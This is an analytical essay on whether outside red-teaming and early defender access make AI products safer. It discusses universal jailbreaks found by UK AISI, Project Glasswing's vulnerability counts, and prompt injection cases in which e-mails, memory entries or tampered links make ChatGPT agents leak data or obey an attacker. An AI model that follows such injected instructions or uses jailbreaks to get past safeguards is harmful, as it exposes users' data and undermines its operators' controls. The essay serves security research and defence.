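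Those three figures imply that only about 27 per cent of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts in all, about 80 were harmless, and by the rule of three the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 4 per cent. In real use the classifier did raise false alarms about conversations on events in the Middle East, although a later step that reviewed several flagged conversations together recognised them as harmless. In the one successful detection that Anthropic describes, the classifier caught the company's own red teamers, not criminals. They did not know that it was running, so this was a fair blind test.

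### Changes that could not wait

The outside review of gpt-oss had to come before the release because OpenAI can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI adopted some of the reviewers' recommendations about its retraining test and rejected others.

OpenAI acknowledges that the reviewers pointed out gaps relevant to its decision to release the model. The gaps were in the evidence, not in the model. A stronger test could have shown that the model was more dangerous than OpenAI thought, so the advice was valuable whatever the result. OpenAI credits the reviewers with improving the test but not with changing its decision.

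OpenAI strengthened DALL-E 2's defences against sexual images before deployment, and this case comes closest to the ideal order of finding a flaw, fixing it and then releasing the product. But testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in the same kind of defence, so the earlier repair evidently did not prevent similar flaws in the next system.

### GPT-5.6 and other releases of 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes testing by UK AISI, four private organisations and the company's own automated systems. It is unusually informative because it includes unfavourable results.

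The private organisations began on 3 June, about five weeks before launch. They used a special connection that behaved like the product but also showed them the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch but does not say how many there were.

UK AISI had similar access and could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them, apparently without making it less capable. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

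OpenAI worries less about a jailbreak that works on only one task, because a serious hacking attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps and the attacker would need a new jailbreak for each. UK AISI's jailbreaks could be reused across tasks, which made them the kind OpenAI considers most important to block. OpenAI released the model knowing that more of them probably existed.

OpenAI's staff provided the clearest measurement of a single fix. They used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 per cent without the jailbreak. With the original safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 per cent of the tasks, and after further mitigations it succeeded on none.

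The repair clearly worked against that attack. But UK AISI was still finding other universal jailbreaks in every round, so a fall from 10 per cent to zero on one known attack is little evidence of protection against the next one. Case reports that list only repaired flaws leave out these continuing discoveries.

The process can also fail when outside testers cannot check a fix, as happened with GPT-5.5, released in April. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

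The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, were better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much worse at the task. OpenAI also retried older cyber jailbreaks, and none produced a working exploit that counted under its benchmark's rules. Retrying old jailbreaks is sensible because it checks whether earlier repairs have survived in a new model.

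However, its staff found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and added mitigations. The outsiders' clean result therefore did not prove that no flaws remained.

SecureBio tested Astra's biological safeguards with the same method it had used on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for Sol. It answered 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. An outside group's repeated measurement is better evidence of progress than a list of patches, although it doesn't show which testers' findings led to the improvement.

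Later that month OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously and can read their users' e-mail. The risk was mainly to the user. Employees and outside testers posed as colleagues and online services and tried to make the agents reveal sensitive information or exceed their instructions. The agents resisted hidden instructions and every attempt to send data from a company address to a private one. But the testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation policies, and the changes worked in the selected scenarios it retested.

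OpenAI released dots with some known vulnerabilities because exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. In 100 automated runs, an attacking model sent 16,600 malicious e-mails, and none succeeded. OpenAI does not say whether these runs came before or after the policy changes. If they came before, people found weaknesses that thousands of automated attempts had missed.

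### How far to trust the cases

These cases show that outsiders find serious flaws and that developers often fix them quickly. The testing has led developers to redesign a classifier and fix a flaw that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, so it is hard to argue that the testing is only for show.

But the companies chose which cases to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their work with the two government institutes on the same day, 12 September 2025, and both presented it as a model for the industry. A developer has little reason to announce that it ignored a tester's warning, and the private assessors OpenAI hires need its approval to publish. Even UK AISI's judgement that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger reached the public in OpenAI's words. In its own trends report, however, the institute said it could still find vulnerabilities in every system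 it tested.

A company's admissions deserve more trust when it would rather not make them. For example, OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to report that UK AISI expected more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, or that dots had known vulnerabilities.

The cases also rarely show what the outsiders added. OpenAI's staff were attacking ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.6 alongside the outsiders, and might have found some of the same flaws. A developer could settle this by publishing how many flaws appeared on both groups' lists. Those numbers would also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws both groups missed.

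Fixes can have drawbacks that a count of fixes leaves out. After Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

None of the cases measures how much misuse was prevented. An experiment that OpenAI ran before launching ChatGPT Agent comes closest. Contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology took two quizzes about producing two biological agents, one with search engines but no AI model and the other with ChatGPT Agent available.

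| Subject of the quiz | Average score without ChatGPT Agent | Average score with it | Difference, with approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 44.7% | 50.5% | +5.8 points (−3 to +15) |
| Second agent | 37.8% | 36.9% | −0.9 points (−13 to +11) |

The ranges in the last column follow from OpenAI's published margins of error, if the groups are treated as independent. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and found none, so a moderate benefit to novices remains possible. The experiment also had no group that used the agent without its safeguards, so it cannot show whether the safeguards kept the scores down or the model would have helped little even without them. It provides even less evidence of how much the outside testers contributed.

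### Does deeper access find flaws sooner?

In many of these cases, the testers had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They could read a monitor's reasoning, see classifier decisions or attack for weeks without losing their accounts. A sceptic can argue that the flaws they found would never have caused harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic say that deeper access lets trusted testers find flaws sooner and more efficiently. A finished jailbreak may also work for people who lacked the access needed to develop it. UK AISI's seven universal jailbreaks worked on early versions of the actual product.

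The published results mostly fit this reply. UK AISI had the deepest documented access to ChatGPT Agent and found the most serious flaws in its biological safeguards. In tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's staff, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks. The private organisations, which were told which requests each stage had blocked, found none that met the criteria.

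Neither comparison isolates the effect of access. UK AISI had months to work on ChatGPT Agent and began with older safeguards, whereas FAR.AI had 40 hours. OpenAI's staff had enormous computing power, and some of the jailbreaks they reported may not have met the criteria applied to the outsiders. CAISI found its two vulnerabilities in the released product, which shows that privileged access is not always necessary.

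Even if deeper access helps testers find a flaw sooner, the benefit depends on how likely attackers were to find it later. As an invented example, suppose attackers spend a total of 10,000 hours on a product. If the flaw takes them 1,000 hours to find on average, they will almost certainly find it, and an early repair is valuable. If it takes them a million hours on average, the chance that they find it is about 1 per cent, and the repair achieves little.

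A developer could test this directly. OpenAI hired four private organisations for GPT-5.6 and four for Astra. If it hires four again for its next model, it could give two of them deep access and the other two ordinary accounts, with the same version and the same number of hours, and compare what they find. The teams with ordinary accounts could then continue for several months on a private copy of the unrepaired version. This would separate the flaws that deep access had found sooner from those that ordinary accounts never reached, which attackers would be least likely to use.

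## Giving security organisations a model before the public

The testing described so far is meant to make an AI product safer. Outside experts can also use a powerful model before its general release to repair software that criminals might attack with it. This could help where ordinary testing is weakest, because criminals who cannot jailbreak one model may find another that they can use. Fixing a flaw in a web browser stops them from exploiting it with any model.

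The developer first gives the model to a limited group of organisations, which use it to search for flaws in their own software and in software that many others depend on. Someone checks that each flaw is real and reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers publish a patch, and users install it. When attackers later get an equally capable model, because the developer releases it or a rival builds one, they find fewer flaws to exploit.

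If maintainers can fix only 20 flaws a week, raising the number of reports from 100 to 200 a week protects nobody sooner, unless it helps them pick the 20 most dangerous. Patches also carry a risk, since an attacker can study one to find the flaw it fixes and then attack users who have not installed it.

A head start can help even if defenders do not finish patching before attackers get the model. Suppose a hospital needs five months to find a flaw and install a patch. If defenders get the model in April and attackers get it in June, the hospital is exposed for three months, until September. If both get it in June, the hospital is exposed for five months. The two-month head start therefore shortens the exposure by two months, as long as a large number of reports does not slow each repair.

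### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It hoped to offer other models of the same class more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, got access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

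The model found flaws that had gone undetected despite years of scrutiny. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Maintainers had patched both by the time of the announcement.

According to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Palo Alto Networks' latest release included over five times as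 many patches as usual. The Mozilla and Palo Alto figures are more useful because they count repairs.

### Patches fell behind discoveries

Better figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. It pays six security firms to reproduce the model's findings and write reports for maintainers. It sends other findings straight to maintainers without this check. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) sent a security mailing list Anthropic's first public counts of reports and patches, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

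| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between these dates the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about 3. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no more arrived. The real backlog of dangerous flaws is smaller, partly because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it and decide that others are not worth fixing. But a published patch protects only the users who install it.

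A shortage of people is the main limit on patching. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Anthropic wrote in May that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, and only 75 of 530 had a patch by then. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that then ran on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks.

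The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking the public to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and it publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that others can later check that it has not altered the details. But VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, noted in June that ten findings were still secret after Anthropic's own 90-day deadline for disclosure.

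About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws but its detailed ledger listed 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. If Glasswing's partners relied on the model's ratings, their count of 10,000 severe flaws may also be too high.

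Garrity also doubted that over 90 per cent of the reviewed findings were real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This objection is weaker because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a withdrawn entry may be a real flaw that somebody had already reported or that Anthropic re-entered after editing its description.

### How long the head start lasted

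On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It also acknowledged that Anthropic had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to launching the model publicly.

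The first partners therefore had nine weeks of access from the announcement, plus their earlier private use, and the newest had at most seven days. Nine weeks is shorter than the 90 days the software industry usually allows between finding a flaw and disclosing it. A maintainer who learned of a flaw on 7 April could still have been working on the patch, within that limit, four weeks after Fable 5's launch.

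However, the partners still had an advantage over attackers after the launch. They received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The partners' advantage lasts until attackers can bypass these safeguards. Anthropic reported at launch that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

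On 12 June the US government interrupted the partners' work by barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including defenders. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, but international partners had to wait longer. Fable 5 returned for all users on 1 July.

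Since then Anthropic has replaced the temporary head start with a more lasting difference in access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Many more defenders can therefore benefit without Anthropic having to trust each of them with direct access to the model. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

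### How much the new model added

Glasswing's results do not show what the partners would have found with older models and the same money. In June, the research group Epoch AI tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the money. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On these tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps.

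The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 142 per cent more severe vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. The rise coincided with both the arrival of Mythos Preview and up to $100 million of free use, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already scanned it with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more vulnerability, of low severity.

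Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in this work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better than its predecessors. This saves time for the people who check and repair flaws, and their time is what the project lacks most. Epoch AI's conclusion is compatible with Garrity's finding, since a model can be better than earlier ones and still exaggerate.

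If Epoch AI is right, part of Glasswing's benefit came from money and organisation, which a company could also provide for work with a public model. Restricting access would still have been worthwhile, because the model's clearest advance was in building attacks, and the restriction kept that ability from criminals while defenders worked. To measure the model's own contribution, a partner could search the same code with an old and a new model on equal budgets and have reviewers judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.

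### OpenAI's programmes for defenders

OpenAI's main programme, Daybreak, relies less on early access. DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* dates it to 12 May 2026 and describes it as building on Trusted Access for Cyber, an existing scheme for vetted users. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 in April, so the main benefit to defenders was fewer restrictions. CyberScoop described three levels at the launch: the ordinary model, a version for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work under tighter control.

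OpenAI later offered the programme in two forms. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and removes safeguards that get in the way of their everyday work. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for riskier tasks. The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* reports that one of these models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, handles requests about finding and exploiting flaws, which general models often refuse.

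The release of GPT-5.6 came closer to a true head start. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported on 1 July that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit the model's initial release to vetted partners. The general release followed in July, so any head start was short.

By September, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, roughly ten times the number of organisations Glasswing had announced by June. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) added $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which OpenAI hoped would be used within six months by defenders with little money, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. The announcement doesn't include the number of flaws fixed, so the programme's effect is harder to judge than Glasswing's.

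Security firms can also bring the models to clients who have no specialists of their own. TrustedSec, one such firm, joined in October and planned to use both versions in its penetration tests and red-team exercises, with each client's permission. Its consultants will check what the models find, because a client needs to know whether an attacker could reach a flaw and what that would cost the business.

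### Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

A head start helps defenders most if repairing software is harder than attacking it, because they then need the extra time. In October, Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested whether it is harder, in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026). They built five software environments around flaws with no published solutions, so that the AI agents could not recall an answer. Four involved flaws the researchers had investigated, and the fifth was a variant they constructed. Each agent had up to three hours to attack the software or repair it. A program scored the result from 0 to 1, and a repair earned credit only if the software still worked.

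Repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores in three. On average across the five, attack led by 0.16. The results varied more between models:

| Model | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Daybreak Blue | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

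No model scored well at repair. Daybreak Blue did no better than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is no sign that vetted access improved the work, although ten comparisons for each model are too few to rule out an improvement. The attack and repair scores use different criteria, so the gap of 0.16 between them does not measure the size of the attackers' advantage. In a separate set of 209 published flaws, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often at attack than at repair, while GPT-5.3-Codex did somewhat better at repair. Results were also better for repair than for attack in tests involving cryptography.

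Many repairs did not last. In 92 of 524 periods of testing, or 18 per cent, another attack succeeded after the agent had stopped the first. In a repeated contest, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This figure overstates the weakness of the repairs, because the attacker could read the patch and also won whenever it broke the software. Each round also continued from the one before, so the 117 rounds are not separate trials.

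The agents worked alone, whereas a human maintainer reviews most real patches. Even so, the study suggests that a developer should give defenders a head start long enough to attack their own patches as well as finish them. Better reports may also help defenders repair more. When Heldt and colleagues told the agents where in the code to look, repair scores rose in three of the five environments and did not fall in the other two.

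### Who benefits, and for how long

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". This description omits about 40 other organisations that had access at the start, though the named partners were mostly very large firms. There is a reasonable case for starting with them, because one repair to Windows or a popular browser protects people who will never use the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on that partner could affect over 100 million people.

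Large firms also have staff to deal with what the model finds, while a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may receive only a long list of reports. Anthropic's initial support included $4 million in donations and $100 million in usage credits, and the $35 million it added for open-source security in August is also in credits. Credits can produce more patches, but they do not pay maintainers to review them.

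Outsiders cannot easily assess how Anthropic selects its partners. Anthropic says that partners must meet its security requirements, but it did not name the 150 organisations it added. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. A company left out has no obvious way to appeal and may compete with one that was included. The same problem could arise with the "trusted partners" in the US government's order on advanced AI. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

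Rival models limit how long this head start can last. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and Epoch AI's estimate implies that the general trend would reach Mythos Preview's level around November, when attacks using AI were already rising. For some work the lead was shorter. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify. In Heldt and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, attacked about as well as Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's safeguards don't apply to GLM-5.3, but patches protect the users who install them whichever model an attacker uses.

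## Records of flaws and misuse after release

If outside testing makes products safer, records of flaws and misuse after release should eventually show it. For AI products, those records are short and full of gaps. Ordinary software has decades of data, which researchers have used to check whether finding and fixing flaws leaves noticeably fewer for attackers.

### Whether repairs use up the flaws

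Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper first presented in 2004, doubted that they do. His argument starts with the cost of a patch. When a company publishes one, attackers learn of the flaw and exploit it on computers whose owners have not yet installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet instead, a criminal may discover the same flaw with probability p and exploit it secretly, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected cost only if

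p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would cost a quarter as much as public ones, p, the probability that criminals will rediscover a given flaw, has to be above 80 per cent. It can be that high only if people find most of a program's flaws during its lifetime, in which case the rate of new discoveries should fall as the program ages.

Rescorla used ICAT, a public database of flaws maintained by NIST, to test whether the rate at which flaws are discovered falls over time. He chose one version each of four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws, Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, Red Hat Linux 7.0 with 51 and FreeBSD 4.0 with 39. None showed a statistically significant decline. He then grouped flaws from a wider range of programs by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate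 of discovery, in which case finding and fixing flaws might not be making software measurably safer.

However, failing to detect a decline does not show that there is none. For FreeBSD, Rescorla's best estimate was that the number of flaws discovered per quarter fell by 0.3 each quarter, but the margin of error included no decline. He acknowledged that single programs have too few flaws for a test that could reliably detect one.

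In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter used better data than ICAT, which often failed to record that old versions of a program contained a flaw, so flaws could look younger than they were. They read through old source code to find out when each of 140 flaws, reported between May 1998 and November 2005, had entered OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Of these flaws, 87 were already present in the oldest version studied.

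Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to be due to chance. Repairs were therefore reducing the number of old flaws left, but slowly. Half of the old flaws eventually reported had lasted at least 2.6 years, and a statistical model suggested that about a third of all the old flaws were still undiscovered after seven and a half years.

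OpenBSD's developers had carried out an extensive security audit before the study period began, and had repaired numerous flaws without reporting them. The 87 old flaws remained despite this work. A developer that tests an AI product for a few weeks should expect to miss some flaws too.

The main weakness of the study is that nobody recorded how many people were looking for flaws, or how skilled they were. Reports would also fall if researchers lost interest in old code. Longer records show a similar trend, though. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covers 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser, and finds that both became less vulnerable. It also finds that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors, so the improvement seems to come from repairing old code.

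Rescorla's argument that patches can help attackers largely does not apply when testers find a flaw before launch, because no users are running the vulnerable version. The argument is also weaker for a service like ChatGPT, because OpenAI can repair its own servers without waiting for customers to install a patch. It still applies to models that people download.

### What bounty hunters add

The browser makers' bug bounties offer some evidence on how much outsiders contribute. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, studied three years of payments by Google and Mozilla:

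| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws found through the bounty | 28% | 24% |

Outsiders accounted for about a quarter of the repaired flaws in the browsers' security advisories, for less than $200,000 a year per browser. Finifter and colleagues judged this cheaper than hiring full-time researchers, and SecurityWeek reported their estimate that bounties were between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective. Most people who earned a bounty earned only one. This suggests the value lay in having many people look, since each might notice something different, and that a company could not easily get the same result by hiring three specialists.

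The quarter is an upper limit on what the bounties added in those years, since employees might have found some of the same flaws a little later. Finifter and colleagues also found that Firefox had many more critical flaws than Chrome and attributed the difference to the browsers' architecture, so design may have mattered more than the search for individual bugs.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses data from Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, to estimate how often a second person finds the same flaw. It concludes that discovery and patching make flaws harder for attackers to find. It also reports that outside bounty hunters, internal security teams and real attackers find significantly different kinds of flaws. This means that the outsiders are not just repeating the employees' work, but also that attackers may be exploiting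 flaws that neither group tends to look for. Among other things, the paper recommends rewarding bounty hunters for spending more time on development versions, which would move some of their work to before release.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

When OpenBSD's developers fix a faulty line of code, the flaw is gone from every computer that installs the fix. A language model's tendency to follow hidden instructions can't be removed by correcting a line, because it comes from the same billions of numbers that make the model follow legitimate instructions. Retraining the model or adding filters makes an attack less likely to work but seldom impossible, and retraining may change how the model behaves in other situations.

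Repairs to an AI model also go out of date sooner than those to an operating system like OpenBSD. In the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied, 61 per cent of the code had not changed in seven and a half years, so early repairs stayed useful. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within about five months in 2026. Some of the repair work carries over, since the company retries old jailbreaks on new models, but there is little reason to expect a gradual decline in flaws like the one in OpenBSD if the system keeps changing.

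Flaws are harder to count in AI products than in conventional software. Even for conventional software, Ozment and Schechter had to decide whether several related reports should count as one vulnerability. This is much harder with jailbreaks, because people can reword the same trick in thousands of ways.

The comparison works better for the software around the model. The code that handles web addresses, log-ins, permissions and stored data is ordinary software, and developers can repair it in the usual way. How quickly a company can fix a flaw in an AI product therefore depends partly on whether the flaw is in the model or in the surrounding software.

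### Three flaws in ChatGPT products

Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show that flaws can remain after launch. Radware's *ZombieAgent* and Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) give the dates of the two security firms' own discoveries. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the third case, which concerns a browser the company launched that October.

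| | ZombieAgent | AgentForger | Attacks on Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT's links to e-mail and other services | Workspace agents, which do office tasks | A browser with a built-in agent |
| Testing reported | Two outside groups attacked the links for two weeks before GPT-5's release | No outside security test mentioned at launch | A human red-teaming campaign, date not given |
| From launch to report | About 7 weeks after GPT-5's release | 43 days | Not given |
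| From report to fix | 81 days | 4 days | Not given; update announced about 2 months after launch |
| Documented exploitation | None | None | None |

Radware gave the name ZombieAgent to a set of prompt injection attacks on ChatGPT. A single malicious e-mail could make ChatGPT send private data to the attacker the next time the victim asked it to do something with the mailbox. Radware also planted lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak later conversations, and showed how the attack could spread to the victim's contacts.

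Outside testers had already attacked this part of the product. They may have missed the flaw, or a later change may have introduced it. The case also shows that attackers can soon find a way around a fix. Radware had reported an earlier attack, ShadowLeak, on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI told the firm on 3 September that it had fixed it. OpenAI had also restricted how ChatGPT could use web addresses, because earlier attacks had used them to send data out. On 26 September, Radware reported ZombieAgent, which got around this restriction.

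Bugcrowd, the platform that receives such reports for OpenAI, confirmed the report within four days by reproducing the attack. OpenAI took another 11 weeks to fix the flaw, a delay that better testers would not have shortened.

It is unclear whether anyone used ZombieAgent to steal data. In a press release, Radware (2026) quoted one of its executives as saying that attackers were "already exploiting" the blind spot created by AI agents, but the release's legal notice classes that remark as a forward-looking statement. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that thefts had occurred. But Radware describes only its own demonstrations and names no victims. The lack of documented thefts is only weak evidence that there were none, because the data left through OpenAI's servers and a victim's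 own security tools would have recorded nothing.

The AgentForger flaw meant that an employee who clicked on a tampered link to the real ChatGPT website would unknowingly create an AI agent that followed an attacker's instructions. The agent had access to every service the employee had already connected and no longer had to ask for approval. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that in Zenity's demonstrations, the agent checked for new instructions every five minutes, found a database password in the company's chat messages and sent colleagues a link to a fake log-in page.

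OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (22 April 2026) describes safeguards against prompt injection and quotes an early customer, but does not mention any outside security test. OpenAI may have commissioned one without saying so. If it did, the testers missed the AgentForger flaw. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* classes it as a form of cross-site request forgery, in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser do something the user never intended. Penetration testers have looked for that kind of flaw in websites for many years.

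Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes a flaw, reported in April 2025, that let a link feed instructions to ChatGPT as soon as the page loaded. OpenAI fixed it, but a similar weakness turned up in a new product a year later. Testers might have caught the later weakness if they had been required to check every new product against a list of past findings.

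The flaw was in ordinary code, so OpenAI could remove it completely by deleting the part of the web address that carried the instructions. OpenAI did not have to retrain a model, which probably helps explain why the repair took four days and not 81. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that nobody had detected any abuse. Zenity published its findings on 23 July, more than six weeks after the repair, so criminals could not have learned of the flaw from Zenity in time to use it.

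The Atlas case is awkward for supporters of outside testing because OpenAI found the problem itself, using a language model it had trained to attack the browser's agent. The model drafts a malicious message, sends it to a simulator and receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It revises the message several times before settling on a final version. One of its attacks made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

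According to OpenAI, the automated attacker used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. It could read the agent's private reasoning, an advantage outsiders usually lack. OpenAI does not report how many attacks the human testers found that the automated attacker missed, so the case shows that automation can add to human testing but does not establish that it can replace it.

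OpenAI responded by training the agent to resist the new attacks, strengthening the safeguards around it, and releasing the update to all Atlas users. But it did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, and it expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so repairs lower the risk without eliminating it.

All three products belong to OpenAI, but other companies have the same problem. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists security flaws that a single researcher published in the first half of August 2025. They affected ten AI tools or groups of tools, including products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Since one person could find that many, the industry's products probably still contain many undiscovered flaws.

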